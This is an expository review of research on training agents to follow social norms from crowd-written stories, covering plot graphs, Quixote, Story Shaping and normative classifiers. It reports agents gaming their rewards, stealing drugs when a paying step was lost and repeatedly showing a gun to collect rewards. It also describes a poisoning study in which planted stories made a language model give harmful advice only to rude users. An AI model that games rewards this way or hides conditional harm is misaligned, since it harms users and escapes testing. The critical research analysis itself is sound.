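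Even with the stricter formula, the evidence is weak. If two events are equally likely to come in either order and five stories mention both, chance alone will produce a 4–1 or 5–0 split, in one direction or the other, 37.5% of the time, and the program will impose an order that doesn't exist. At a threshold of 0.95, the level many scientists would expect, even five stories that all agreed would not be enough.

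The researchers were lenient because many events in these collections have only four or five sentences each, and a demanding test would leave most of the graph without any order. The threshold also varies between graphs. It is 0.75 for the bank robbery in the thesis and 0.6 for the same robbery in the interactive-narrative paper.

An arrow shows that one event comes before another, but not why. A customer opens the door before entering because it is physically necessary, pays before leaving because the shop and the law require it, and buys popcorn before finding a seat because that is convenient. Li and colleagues noticed that some of their arrows seem to reflect causes and others only the usual order. Li's program treats every arrow as a necessary condition when it generates stories.

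### Loops and missing arrows

Ordering events two at a time can produce a contradiction even if every story is consistent. Suppose that in four stories the customer reads the menu, joins the line and then takes out a wallet. In four others the customer joins the line, takes out a wallet and then reads the menu, and in another four the customer takes out a wallet, reads the menu and then joins the line. Eight of the twelve stories put the menu before the line, eight put the line before the wallet, and eight put the wallet before the menu. Each majority passes the test, but together they form a loop, so no event can come first. In elections, this is called Condorcet's paradox.

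Li and colleagues broke simple loops by deleting the arrow with the lowest confidence. They relied on a high threshold to prevent more complex loops. A high threshold also removes arrows that belong in the graph, so they added a repair step.

The repair compares the number of steps between two events in the graph with the average number of steps between them in the stories. The graph distance follows the shortest path, or is zero if the graph doesn't order the events. The graph error is the average of the squared differences between the two distances.

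Suppose the graph has an arrow from ordering to paying, but eating has no arrows because the evidence for them fell just short. In the stories, eating comes on average two steps after ordering, but the graph distance between them is zero, so the squared difference is four. Paying is one step after ordering, so an arrow from paying to eating would make the distance two. The program adds the arrow if it creates no loop and doesn't raise the total error. It starts with the pairs whose graph distance falls furthest short of their distance in the stories, and continues until it finds no more improvements.

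Over 32 combinations of settings, this reduced the error by an average of 21.0% for fast food and 7.5% for the cinema date. The error can't fall to zero, because some events can happen in either order. For example, the fast-food customer can choose a meal before or after joining the line.

A lower error means that the graph is closer to the average story, but the graph may still be wrong. The repair also adds arrows that had failed the test of evidence, because they make the spacing look normal. Li found that for some activities the graphs matched human intuition better if the program ignored the error and added every candidate arrow that didn't create a loop, which suggests that the error is only a rough guide.

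The thesis therefore offers another method. It places events on numbered levels and allows arrows only from a lower number to a higher one, which makes loops impossible. A standard optimisation program then looks for the arrangement that keeps the most high-confidence arrows. This method can use a threshold of only 0.5 because it removes loops without raising the threshold for the whole graph. It keeps more arrows, so it allows fewer variations and may turn more habits into requirements.

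### Alternatives and optional steps

The script that allowed a customer to drive up to the window and then sit down at a table had the right events but no way to keep them apart. Li's group dealt with this by looking for pairs of events that rarely appear in the same story. The measure is mutual information, which compares how often two events occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

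MI = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum covers four cases: both events occur, only the first occurs, only the second occurs, or neither occurs. The program marks two events as mutually exclusive if the presence of one predicts the absence of the other and their MI is above a threshold (0.05 for the bank robbery).

Suppose the robber hands over a note in 30 of 60 robbery stories and demands the money aloud in 30. If the two events were unrelated, about 15 stories would contain both. If only 5 do, MI is about 0.24, and the program treats the note and the spoken demand as alternatives. In a story it generates, a robber who hands over a note won't also ask for the money aloud.

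Sometimes the arrows and exclusions conflict. In the robbery graph, John may cover his face before he enters the bank, and if he does, Sally doesn't greet him. If covering his face has to come before the greeting but also rules it out, the greeting can never happen. The program resolves this by making the earlier event optional, so Sally can greet John if he hasn't covered his face.

The robbery graph in the Li and colleagues paper on interactive narratives has 31 events and was built from 60 stories. A search found at least 149,148 different stories in it. The researchers thought most of the graph's exclusions, which keep certain events from occurring in the same story, were sensible, but found some too strict. For instance, the graph doesn't allow John to demand money if Sally gives him the bag.

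The program can also treat two events as mutually exclusive because writers leave one of them out. Writers who mentioned finding a table, for example, tended not to mention sitting down. The program can't distinguish events that imply each other from events that rule each other out, since few stories mention both in either case. This does no harm in fiction, and Li even wanted the program to exclude duplicate descriptions of one event, but it could be serious when the program is learning norms. If half the writers mentioned paying and the other half mentioned only taking the receipt, the graph might include taking the receipt as an alternative to paying.

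### How good the graphs are

To check the plot graph for a cinema date, Li and colleagues paid 144 workers to judge the order of its events. The researchers sampled 30 pairs of events that the graph ordered, with no event in between, and 29 pairs that it left unordered. For each pair, workers chose which event was more likely to come first or answered that they couldn't tell.

Across all pairs, the workers agreed with the graph 53% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On pairs where the workers were unanimous, the graph matched their answer 76% of the time. Agreement was 70% where the graph had an arrow and 28% where it had none, which is below the rate for guessing.

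The pairs on which all workers agreed show the same contrast. By the paper's percentages, there were 17 such pairs, and the graph ordered 12 of them. It was right about all 12 ordered pairs but only 1 of the 5 it left unordered. For the other 4, every worker gave the same order, but the graph had no arrow.

The researchers attribute part of this to the question workers were asked. A worker may think one order is more likely without thinking the other impossible, while a missing arrow in the graph means only that both orders are possible. This explanation is reasonable where workers disagreed, but not very convincing for the 4 pairs on which they all agreed. The method that puts events on levels did somewhat better in Li's thesis, with 57% agreement over all pairs and 34% on unordered ones.

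Missing arrows matter more when the graph guides an agent's conduct than when it is used to write fiction, because the agent might leave the shop before paying. A false arrow only makes the agent do things in a needlessly fixed order.

The same research group also tested the stories that the graphs generate. *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, 2013) reports that stories about a new topic were comparable in quality to simple stories by untrained people. In a similar test described in the thesis, 450 workers edited stories about the bank robbery until they made sense, by adding, deleting or moving events. Li counted the edits. Some of the stories came from the original writers, some came from the graph, and others were random lists of the graph's events that ignored the arrows and exclusions.

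| Average per story | Written by workers | Generated from the graph | Random events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events at the start | 12.8 | 23.1 | 23.0 |
| Events added | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Events deleted | 0.30 | 0.76 | 2.29 |
| Events moved | 0.57 | 4.88 | 14.67 |

The generated stories contain about the right events. Editors added slightly more to them than to the human stories, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two events, waiting in line and opening the door, accounted for 64.5% of the deletions, and without them the generated stories needed no more deletions than the human ones. Editors moved about 21% of the events in a generated story and 4% in a human one, so "comparable" is too generous a description of the order of events. Some of the moves were probably matters of taste, and in 32.3% of cases the graph already allowed the order that the editor preferred.

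Coherence is also a low standard for ethics, because a story in which John robs the bank, thanks Sally and drives away can be coherent.

Guzdial, Harrison and colleagues, in *Crowdsourcing Open Interactive Narrative*, had 120 people play through the robbery and the cinema date as text games and mark anything that made no sense. A third used the learned graphs, a third used graphs that an expert had corrected, and a third used graphs with random arrows and exclusions. For the robbery, the median number of errors marked was 3 with both the learned and the corrected graphs, and 12.5 with the random one. For the cinema date, it was 10 with the learned graph, 3 with the corrected one and 18.5 with the random one.

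Many of the extra errors in the cinema date came from the first four events. Some writers started at Sally's home and others at the cinema, so a player could meet Sally at the cinema and then have to drive to her house. Without those four events, the median for the learned graph fell from 10 to 5. All three versions used the same events, so the comparison measures how well the program connected events, not how well it found them.

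### What happens to rare events

The method assumes, as Li states, that "salient concepts are mentioned more frequently than non-salient concepts." An event has to appear often enough to form a group, and its sentences have to be similar enough for OPTICS to find them. It then has to appear in enough of the same stories as another event for the program to connect the two with an arrow. Under the thesis formula, an event that never shares more than two stories with any other event can't be connected. The program leaves events without connections out of the finished graph.

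Dropping events that few stories mention is a sensible way to remove noise, but it can't distinguish a silly remark from an important exception. Suppose that one story in twenty about a pharmacy includes someone who lets a sick person go to the front of the line. On average, 60 stories would contain three mentions. If a group needs at least four sentences, as it did for the robbery, the event will be kept only about 35% of the time, even if the program recognises every mention. The program found only about half the links between matching sentences in the pharmacy stories, so the real chance would be lower.

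Li drew two graphs of the cinema date from the same stories, one with each ordering method. The graph that places events on levels includes "show tickets" and "hug", but the one that uses the threshold and repair step has neither. Hugging is optional on a date, but showing a ticket at the door is required. The second graph omits this required step because its place in the order was uncertain.

Lowering the minimum can also let in events that don't suit the story. The two events that editors deleted most often from the generated robbery stories were waiting in line and opening the door, which few writers had mentioned. Waiting in line appears 6 times in the 60 stories and opening the door 9 times, which was enough for both to enter the graph. An ethics researcher would like to keep a courtesy such as waiting in line, though perhaps not when the character is robbing a bank.

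Collecting more stories would help with rare events, because the minimum is a fixed number, not a share. With 200 stories instead of 60, the sick customer would appear about ten times. At Li's rates, the stories would cost only $120 to $200. But any odd remark that one writer in twenty makes would also meet the minimum, and a step that everyone considers too obvious to mention would still be missing.

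The researchers also propose a second round of crowd work, and the published graphs are drawn as if this round had already been done. Workers would remove the sentences that don't belong in each group. Other workers would choose one sentence to summarise the group, and then try to find a place for the removed sentences. In a preliminary trial on the robbery stories, Li found that this could raise purity, the share of sentences that belong with the majority of their group, from the program's 72.2% to 89.8%, about as good as agreement between people. The procedure improves existing groups but has no step for creating a new group from a rare event.

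Li and colleagues suggest asking workers about pairs of events whose order is uncertain. Limiting the questions to those pairs makes sense because asking about every pair would cost much more than the stories did. The cinema date has 56 events, which form 1,540 pairs, and asking ten people about each pair would cost roughly $370 to $620 at the rates the researchers paid. The answers could restore an arrow from paying to leaving if paying is already in the graph.

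To find missing events, a researcher has to ask for something other than a typical visit. Li and colleagues mention asking the crowd for interesting variations, and cite Boujarwah, Abowd and Arriaga, who asked people how a script could be violated. Guzdial and colleagues suggest asking what problems might arise during an activity and how people would resolve them. These proposals seem the most useful for ethics, because asking what could go wrong at a pharmacy might well bring up both the customer who doesn't pay and the one who is too ill to wait. Both groups left the proposals as future work and mainly wanted more varied stories.

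An expert could also correct the graph, as one did for Guzdial and colleagues' comparison version. That expert added and removed connections until the stories stopped improving, then took suggestions from outside specialists. The researchers concede that having a person write an interactive story was still the cheapest way to get one. For a robot that only visits pharmacies, the graph would have a few dozen events, and an expert reading it could notice that paying was missing.

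## How does an agent learn from the stories, and what do errors do to its behaviour?

Even a perfect plot graph can't train an agent directly, because its events are groups of English sentences and the agent can only take the actions its world provides. Quixote connects these events to the agent's actions. Harrison and Riedl built it so that people who can't program could train video game characters, and they tested it on stories that crowd workers had written.

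Quixote cleans the stories with Li's method and then lists the versions of the activity that the plot graph allows. Harrison and Riedl call each version a plot, which is a sequence of events such as entering the bank, showing the gun and leaving with the money. The program then matches events to actions, arranges the plots in a tree and sets the rewards. The agent learns from those rewards by Q-learning.

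### Matching events to actions

Each action has a short label in English, such as "Sally presses the alarm". To compare labels with events, Quixote uses word2vec, a program that turns every word into a vector (a list of numbers), with similar vectors for words that people use in similar contexts. Quixote adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence, does the same for the label, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two sums. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Since an event usually contains several sentences, Quixote averages over them:

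sim(E, A) = (1/n) Σ cos(e, A)

E is the event, n is the number of sentences in it, e is the vector of one sentence, and A is the vector of the action's label. If the result is above a threshold that the researcher sets, Quixote treats the action as a way of carrying out the event. An event can match several actions, and an action can match several events. If an event matches no action, Quixote deletes it from every plot.

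This is a crude way to compare sentences. Adding vectors ignores word order, so "John gives Sally the money" and "Sally gives John the money" get the same vector, though the difference matters in a story about a bank robbery. Words with opposite meanings also tend to have similar vectors, because people use them in similar sentences. When Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl tried this on the pharmacy errand, the event of going to the pharmacy matched both going inside it and going outside it.

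Mistakes in grouping the sentences can also spoil a match. Suppose four of an event's five sentences have a similarity of 0.85 to the right action, and the fifth, grouped with them by mistake, has a similarity of 0.3. The average is 0.74, so with a threshold of 0.8, Quixote would miss the match and delete the event, even though four of the five writers described it clearly.

### The plot tree

Quixote combines the plots into a tree by merging those that start the same way. The root is the start of the activity, each branch is a possible next event, and each path from the root to a final event is one plot. If some customers go to the bank first and others see the doctor first, the tree splits at the root.

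The agent's state includes its location, what it carries, and its position in the tree. An action earns a story reward only if it matches an event directly below the agent's position in the tree. The agent then moves down to that event, and the events directly below it can earn the next reward.

Without the tree, an agent could collect the same reward for ever. Suppose that entering and leaving the bank each earned 2 every time. With a discount factor of 0.9, as in Harrison and Riedl's experiment, walking in and out endlessly would be worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20, and the agent might never start the robbery. With the tree, the agent earns the reward for entering the bank only once, and going in again wastes a step unless the plot includes a second visit.

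The agent's position in the tree also records what it has done. Only an agent that has paid can move past the payment step, so its position shows whether it paid before leaving the shop, provided that the tree includes paying. Training takes longer, however, because the agent has to learn what to do at each position separately.

### What each action earns

An action that advances the plot earns a reward of twice its similarity to the story event it matches, so a similarity of 0.9 earns 1.8. Every other action earns −1. Harrison and Riedl chose these values because they worked acceptably in practice. The penalty discourages wandering, but the agent will still take a few penalized steps when they lead to a rewarded event.

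Every event adds to the total reward, so a long plot earns more than a short one unless its extra events take too many unrewarded steps to reach. The agent earns its points by going through the story, with no separate reward for getting away with the money.

Quixote's published reward does not distinguish a story's protagonist from its antagonist, although Georgia Tech announced Quixote as a system that learns to act like the protagonist and not the antagonist. In a bank robbery, the protagonist is the robber. Harrison and Riedl used a single policy to choose the actions of the robber, the teller and the police, and rewarded all three for moving the plot along.

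### Robbery World

Robbery World is a small simulation with three characters: John the robber, Sally the teller and the police. Characters can be inside or outside the bank, and the objects include a cash register, a bag, a note and a gun. There are 97 possible actions, such as showing the gun, opening the register, pressing the alarm and shooting someone. The scenario ends when John leaves with the money, is arrested or dies. The experiment tests only whether the characters follow the stories they learned from, not whether stories about robbery can teach ethics.

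Harrison and Riedl used Li's 60 robbery stories. Cleaning produced about 350,000 plots, most of which differ only in the order of events. Each agent trained for 500,000 episodes (complete attempts at the scenario). It chose many of its actions at random at first, and fewer as training went on.

Two agents first learned without stories, and both found efficient solutions that didn't look much like a bank robbery. One earned a reward for reaching any ending, and it learned to have the police arrive immediately and arrest John before he had taken anything. The other earned a reward only if John left with the money, and it learned to have him walk in, open the register, take the money and walk out without dealing with Sally.

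The researchers then matched events to actions by hand and trained an agent with Quixote's rewards. Its actions followed one of the plots. Finally, they let the program do the matching, with three thresholds.

| Threshold | Plots left | Positions in the tree | What the characters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | Carried out a robbery without any police |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Behaved much as they did with hand-made matching |
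| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | John showed Sally the gun again and again |

The number of plots falls so sharply because deleting events makes many plots identical. For example, two plots that differ only in when the police arrive become the same plot once that event is deleted.

At 0.8, Quixote found no match between the police's actions and the events that involved them, so it deleted those events and the police no longer appeared. At 0.7, it missed only two of the matches that mattered to the hand-matched agent's robbery: Sally taking the money from the register and the police arriving. The agent performed both anyway, presumably because Sally can't hand over money that is still in the register and the police can't arrest anyone before they arrive.

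At a threshold of 0.6, Quixote made false matches. It found a match for the event "John sees Sally", which corresponds to no action in Robbery World, and it also matched many other events to showing Sally the gun. Suppose that three events in a row match this action at a similarity of 0.6. Each showing earns 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so three of them earn 3.6, or about 3.25 after discounting. An event that truly matches its action at 0.9 earns 1.8, but if the agent needs two unmatched steps to reach it, losing 1 for each, its total is −0.2, so it does much better by showing the gun three times.

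The tree can't prevent this. It stops the agent from earning a reward twice for the same event, but here, each time John shows the gun, he completes a different event. According to the agent's records, John has seen Sally, approached her and so on, when all he has done is show her the gun.

Harrison and Riedl lowered the threshold to imitate worse language processing. This fits the false matches at 0.6, but the strict threshold of 0.8 also caused errors by missing true matches. Raising the threshold therefore reduces false matches but misses more true ones. A threshold of 0.7 worked well in Robbery World, but nothing suggests that the same value would suit a pharmacy.

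### A test that every agent passed

All the story-trained agents, including the one with the gun, passed the main test, which was consistency. Harrison and Riedl call a policy consistent if its best sequence of actions corresponds to a plot used for training. They admit that the behaviour at 0.6 is only "technically consistent" and that most people would probably find it unnatural.

The agent earned its rewards by following a plot. The test was hard to fail because it checked whether the agent had followed one, using the same plots and matches as the training. Quixote had deleted the police from the plots, so they were also missing from the standard for judging the agent. It had matched showing the gun to "John sees Sally", and the test counted that match as correct. A pass is therefore evidence that Q-learning worked, but weak evidence that the behaviour resembled what the crowd workers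 wrote.

The comparison with the agents trained without stories was also uneven. Harrison and Riedl assumed perfect matching when they judged the agent that had John arrested immediately, and by that standard it had skipped most of the story. It would have been fairer to judge every agent by the hand-made matches, under which a second look at the gun would not have counted as seeing Sally.

People make more independent judges. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl had 83 people watch replays of agents in Pharmacy World, the simulated errand to buy drugs, and choose the more humanlike of two. They compared the Quixote agent with one rewarded only for bringing the drugs home, and with one that copied the majority choice of three human players. In 108 comparisons with the agent rewarded only for bringing the drugs home, viewers chose Quixote 74 times, the other agent 20 times, and neither 14 times. In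 91 comparisons with the agent that copied human players, they chose Quixote 14 times and the other agent 42 times.

The viewers seem to have noticed how Quixote switched between tasks. If the clinic didn't give it a prescription, it went to the bank before trying the doctor, because that was efficient, while the human players kept trying to get the prescription first. The viewers' judgements were also noisy. When the first examination succeeded, the Quixote agent and the human copy behaved identically, yet 12 of the 33 viewers picked one of them as more humanlike. All 33 saw an agent trained with hand-made matches, so the study didn't measure how people would react to matching errors.

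### When a missing match leads to theft

Pharmacy World shows more clearly how matching errors could affect an agent's ethics, because the agent can easily misbehave there. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl deleted single events from the tree, as if the program had failed to match them, and retrained the agent. Most deletions did no harm, but the agent stole when the deleted event was withdrawing the money, buying strong drugs or buying weak drugs.

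This happens because stealing the drugs takes one action, picking them up, while buying them takes two, asking for them and then paying. Once the buying event is missing from the tree, none of these actions earns a reward, so buying carries a total penalty of 2 and stealing a penalty of 1.

In Robbery World, by contrast, the agent restored the missing steps without any reward for them. It couldn't continue the robbery without those steps, whereas it can continue the pharmacy errand without paying. Reinforcement learning leads the agent to restore a missing step when the task can't continue without it. It gives the agent no incentive to restore a step that only a norm requires, and those are the steps that the stories were supposed to teach.

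False matches can also lead the agent to steal. In another test, the story event of buying strong drugs matched two actions, purchasing them and picking them up. Picking them up without asking is stealing, but both actions advanced the plot. The agent stole unless the reward for purchasing was high enough to make up for the extra step. Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl suggest weighting the reward by the level of confidence in the match.

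The Robbery World reward does this, but its base reward is too small to solve the problem. Suppose purchasing matches the event perfectly and earns 2. Asking first carries a penalty of 1, so the total is 1. Picking up the drugs, falsely matched at 0.6, earns 1.2 in a single step, so the agent steals even though the program correctly rated purchasing as a far better match. In general, for the agent to choose the better match, the difference in similarity times the base reward must exceed the penalty for the extra steps. With a base of 2 and one extra step, the difference must be more than 0.5, which is impossible if every accepted match is at least 0.6. With a base of 10, a difference of just over 0.1 would be enough.

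Pharmacy World did use a base of 10, which the researchers also chose by hand. They conclude that the rewards need precise tuning wherever an unacceptable alternative exists. This weakens the case for the method, because someone who tunes the rewards to exclude unacceptable alternatives has already specified part of the ethics.

### Errors in the stories

The experiments tested errors in matching, but they did not compare agents trained on careful stories with agents trained on careless ones. Every Robbery World agent that used stories started from the same 60 stories and 350,000 plots, and the researchers wrote the Pharmacy World stories themselves.

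The deletion test still helps predict the effect of one type of story error. If every writer leaves out paying, the tree lacks that event just as it would after a failed match, and the agent will steal for the same reason. Partial omissions are harder to predict. Suppose half the plots include paying. The agent looks for the plot with the highest total reward, so in the same situation it will either always pay or never pay, whereas a program that picked plots at random would pay half the time. If paying earns 2, the agent pays when the till is one step out of the way but not when it is three steps away.

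Omissions would also have affected the Pharmacy World agents through their rewards. Harrison and Riedl multiplied the base reward of 10 by the share of stories that contained the event, reasoning that writers more often include events that matter to the outcome. An event in every story earned 10, and an event in one story out of five earned 2. If writers leave out whatever seems obvious, the norms that everybody shares earn the smallest rewards. The Robbery World version weights rewards by similarity instead, so a rarely mentioned event earns as much as a common one if it survives the cleaning.

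Missing arrows would also matter, because the tree contains every order of events that the plot graph permits. If the graph permitted leaving before paying, the agent would do that whenever it was quicker, and would still pass the consistency test.

### One story instead of many

*Learning Norms from Stories* later objected that crowdsourced stories are expensive. Each story is cheap, but every new activity needs its own set of them. *Story Shaping*, a 2023 successor from Riedl's group, needs only one story and no plot graph.

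The agent plays text games, in which the player reads a description of a scene and types commands. A program breaks the example story into facts with three parts. From "I drink coffee in the kitchen", for instance, it extracts ⟨you, drink, coffee⟩ and ⟨you, in, kitchen⟩. The agent keeps a similar list of facts about the game, and whenever it adds one that is also in the story, it earns a reward. Its total reward at each step is:

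r′ = r + αnρ + βx

Here r is the game's own score, n is the number of new facts that match the story, ρ is the reward for each match, and x is a bonus for discovering things. The weights α and β set how much the story reward and the discovery bonus count. Only new facts earn the story reward, so the agent gains nothing by drinking the same coffee again.

In one of the games, a man wakes up and has to get to work. He can leave at once or have a shower and eat a Pop-Tart first, and the story mentions both. The researchers compared agents with and without a story over 20 runs of each game.

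| Game | Points for acts in the story: with story | Without story | Steps taken: with story | Without story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting to work | 3.90 of 4 | 0.40 | 16.30 | 7.25 |
| Buying clothes | 3.70 of 4 | 0.90 | 12.35 | 6.30 |
| Seeing a doctor | 6.70 of 8 | 0.70 | 19.15 | 14.30 |

Following the story took longer, but both agents won equally often. In the first game, the points are for showering and eating the Pop-Tart, both of which were in the story the agent followed. The researchers present the points as a measure of common sense and social norms, but as in Robbery World, the test mostly shows that the agent learned what it had earned rewards for.

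The human comparisons are better evidence. People who read transcripts of the first game thought the story-trained agent showed more common sense 64% of the time and the agent without a story 9% of the time, with the rest undecided. The figures were 67% and 8% for buying clothes, and 54% and 23% for the doctor. The difference in the doctor game could be due to chance, since each game had only about a dozen judges. We can't learn much about theft from these results, because in the printed example of the clothes game, the agent without a story also gives the staff money before taking anything.

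*Story Shaping* works well even when stories don't fit the agent's world. ChatGPT wrote some stories without detailed information about the games, and it mentioned a cup of coffee and a shopping-centre directory that weren't in them. The agents still completed every game, and the judges still preferred them on common sense. An agent gets no reward for a fact that can never come true, but it can still get the other rewards. In a plot tree, an impossible event would block everything below it, so Quixote has to delete such events first.

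A story that fits the game world but is wrong could still mislead the agent, and with only one story there are no others to correct the error. If the writer forgets about paying, the agent earns no story reward for paying. The method also deliberately ignores the order of events and leaves the agent to discover any necessary order by trial and error. The agent will learn that it has to enter a shop before buying anything, but it won't learn that it should pay before eating the sandwich unless the game enforces that order.

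An agent trained this way learns from bad examples as readily as from good ones. In a fantasy game, one story described a thug who takes revenge on a watchmaker by killing him. Judges were given transcripts from two agents and told to find the thug, and 73% correctly chose the agent trained on that story. This was the highest rate among the four characters, which also included a thief, a tramp and an adventurer. The result is a success for a game designer, but anyone who wants a well-behaved agent has to choose the story carefully, because the training has no step that filters out bad behaviour.

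### Language models trained on stories

Some recent work on text-game agents does not use stories. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), for example, leaves a trained agent unchanged and uses classifiers to steer its choices while it plays. Meanwhile, researchers now use stories to train language models, which are programs that learn to predict text and can then hold conversations or carry out tasks. They fine-tune an existing model, meaning they continue its training on the new stories. Learning to predict the stories changes the model's behaviour, without a plot tree or action matching.

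Training a model on stories can improve its behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to behave. Adding about 12,000 machine-written stories about AI systems behaving well reduced misconduct in their tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The narration gives the character's reasons, which Li's rule of one verb per sentence had largely kept out of the crowd-written stories. The researchers don't know which features of the stories produced the effect. Stories also may not be the best material, because *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that fiction about well-behaved AI systems worked substantially less well than synthetic data made directly for alignment.

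A few bad stories can lead a model to give harmful advice. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 machine-written stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person seeking advice becomes insulting, and the helper responds with advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful. When tested in ordinary conversations on other subjects, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of the conversations with a rude user and in none of those with a polite one. A model trained only on the good stories did so in 0.9% of the conversations with a rude user.

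The bad stories made up 1.7% of the collection. In a set of 60, that would be one story, and Li's method would almost certainly discard the sentences describing the bad advice because no other writer mentioned it. Quixote is therefore likely to lose a rare but important exception, whereas a language model may learn a rare piece of misconduct and show it only in certain circumstances. Someone who tested this model politely would never have found the problem. However, the researchers deliberately planted the same pattern in all 100 stories. Crowd workers' careless errors would vary more, so they might do less harm.

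Language models also learn from details that a list of events would omit. In another experiment, the helper always gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the body language described in the narration hinted at whether the helper enjoyed the work. After training on helpers who seemed to like it, the model Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 66% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral narration and 16% after training on helpers who seemed to dislike it.

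Which character performs an act also matters. The researchers gave helpful characters one odd habit and dismissive characters another, and trained a model on both. The model showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. This result is closer to Georgia Tech's description of an agent that imitates the protagonist than to anything in Quixote's reward. It suggests that a bad act in the training data is more dangerous when a likeable character does it than when an obvious villain does. But the model had learned both habits, and when the researchers instructed it to be dismissive, it showed the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters' habit.

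## How does the wording of crowd-written text change an agent's choices?

Quixote needs a new set of stories for every activity, so an agent trained on stories about pharmacies hasn't learned how to behave at a post office. A second design, partly by the same researchers, avoids the need for new stories by replacing the script with a normative classifier, a model that scores a written description of an act as normative (what a given society expects) or non-normative. The agent pursues whatever task its designers set, and the scores push it towards acceptable ways of doing it. But the classifier takes only text, so someone has to describe each of the agent's actions in words, and a different description of the same action can get a different score.

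### A classifier trained on a comic strip

The classifier in *Learning Norms from Stories* learned from *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in which Gallant is always the polite boy and Goofus the rude one. The researchers took the text of strips from 1995 to 2017 and labeled Gallant's actions normative and Goofus's non-normative. They replaced the names with pronouns so the classifier couldn't sort the sentences by name. This gave them 1,387 sentences, half for training and half for testing.

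Their best model was BERT, a language model that processes a whole sentence at once. It labelled 61.4% of the test sentences correctly before training on the strip and 90.8% afterwards. Twenty people given the same kind of task scored 81.8%.

A label counts as correct if it matches the strip. The program had trained on almost 700 sentences by the strip's own writers, so it could learn how they usually signal that a boy is about to misbehave. The people presumably had no such practice, and they saw single sentences without the pictures. The result therefore doesn't show that the program understands manners better than people do.

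The researchers also tried the classifier on two unfamiliar sources, an old handbook of story plots called *Plotto* and science fiction plot summaries from fan sites. Crowd workers supplied the correct labels, and the researchers kept only sentences on which the workers mostly or entirely agreed. Accuracy fell to 74.1% on *Plotto* and 65.0% on science fiction.

Even these figures overstate how well the classifier did. The published precision and recall imply that about 74% of the *Plotto* sentences and 63% of the science fiction sentences shared one label, so a program that gave every sentence the more common label would have done about as well. The classifier had still learned something, since it found about half of the *Plotto* sentences with the less common label. After some further training on labelled sentences from each source, accuracy rose to 83.8% for *Plotto* and 87.4% for science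 fiction.

### Fifty workers and three text worlds

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used the classifier to steer agents without training it further on the new settings. They built three small text worlds where the agent recognises its situation from a few facts and picks from a list of available commands.

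Good conduct affects the agent's task differently in each of the three worlds. In Playground World, a child collects sports gear, puts it on, joins a team meeting and goes out to play. The child can also help or interrupt teammates, and neither affects the task. In Superhero World, a hero has to get information about a bank robbery and then stop it. The hero can do this quickly by beating the informant and shooting the robber, or take longer by doing the informant a favour, asking about the robbery and persuading the robber to surrender. In Clerk World, a post office worker finds and stamps forms. The clerk can stop to help a customer or a colleague, but each time, one form stops earning a reward.

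The commands are terse, and the researchers didn't want their own choice of words to decide the results, so they asked 50 workers on Mechanical Turk to write fuller descriptions. Each worker saw a setting, a character's role and an action, and wrote a phrase about how such a person would perform it. In the paper's example, the character is a shopper in a grocery aisle, the action is "Eat carrot", and the answer is "He ate the carrot but it was gross." The researchers discarded incomplete answers and kept three randomly chosen descriptions of each action.

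In the carrot sentence, the worker added an opinion about the carrot and didn't say whether the shopper paid for it. The classifier scores the sentence with that opinion and omission, even though the agent's action in the game is the same however the worker describes it.

### Three ways to combine the scores

The classifier gives each description two raw scores, N for normative and X for non-normative. Either score can be negative. The *margin* is N − X, and when it is positive, the classifier leans towards normative.

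The agent itself consists of two networks. One, the actor, gives each available action a score L(a) and converts the scores into probabilities. The other estimates how much reward will follow. Al Nahian and colleagues tried three ways of adding the classifier to this agent, all named after the strip:

GG-pos: r′ = r × N

GG-mix: r′ = r × (N − X)

GG-shaped: L′(a) = L(a) × (N − X)

Here r is the task reward. GG-pos and GG-mix change the reward the agent learns from. GG-shaped leaves the reward unchanged and changes the agent's preferences when it chooses an action, a technique called policy shaping.

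Every version earned the full task reward in Playground World and Superhero World, as did an agent without the classifier, but they behaved differently. In Superhero World, the agent without the classifier favoured the violent route because it was shorter, while GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful route. GG-shaped chose peaceful acts more than half the time, but not consistently. In Playground World, about 40% of the actions of GG-pos and GG-shaped were optional ones that the researchers counted as normative. The agent without the classifier learned to skip these.

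The ranking reversed in Clerk World. GG-pos and GG-mix, like the agent without the classifier, hardly ever helped anyone. GG-shaped helped much more often, but reached only about 40% of the highest task score.

### Zeros and negative numbers

Al Nahian and colleagues think that GG-pos and GG-mix ignored the customers because the moral reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. Judging by the formulas, a simpler explanation is that helping a customer earns no task reward, so r is zero at that step and multiplying it by any classifier score, however high, still gives zero. Multiplication therefore can't give an agent a reason to do a kind act that the task doesn't reward, though it can make rewarded acts more or less attractive.

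By the same reasoning, GG-pos should have had no reason to help teammates in Playground World, yet it performed many optional acts there. The counting method may explain this. The paper defines normative actions as all available actions that are off the shortest route and don't make the task fail. Read literally, the definition includes interrupting a teammate, so some of the 40% may be idle or even rude. The code may also have differed from the printed formula.

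Negative numbers cause a different problem in GG-shaped. It multiplies the actor's score for an action by the classifier's margin, so an action with a negative score and a negative margin ends up with a positive score. Suppose the actor scores helping at 1 and shooting at −2, which makes the probability of shooting about 5%. If the classifier gives helping a margin of 1 and shooting a margin of −1.5, the new scores are 1 × 1 = 1 for helping and −2 × −1.5 = 3 for shooting, and the probability of shooting rises to 88%.

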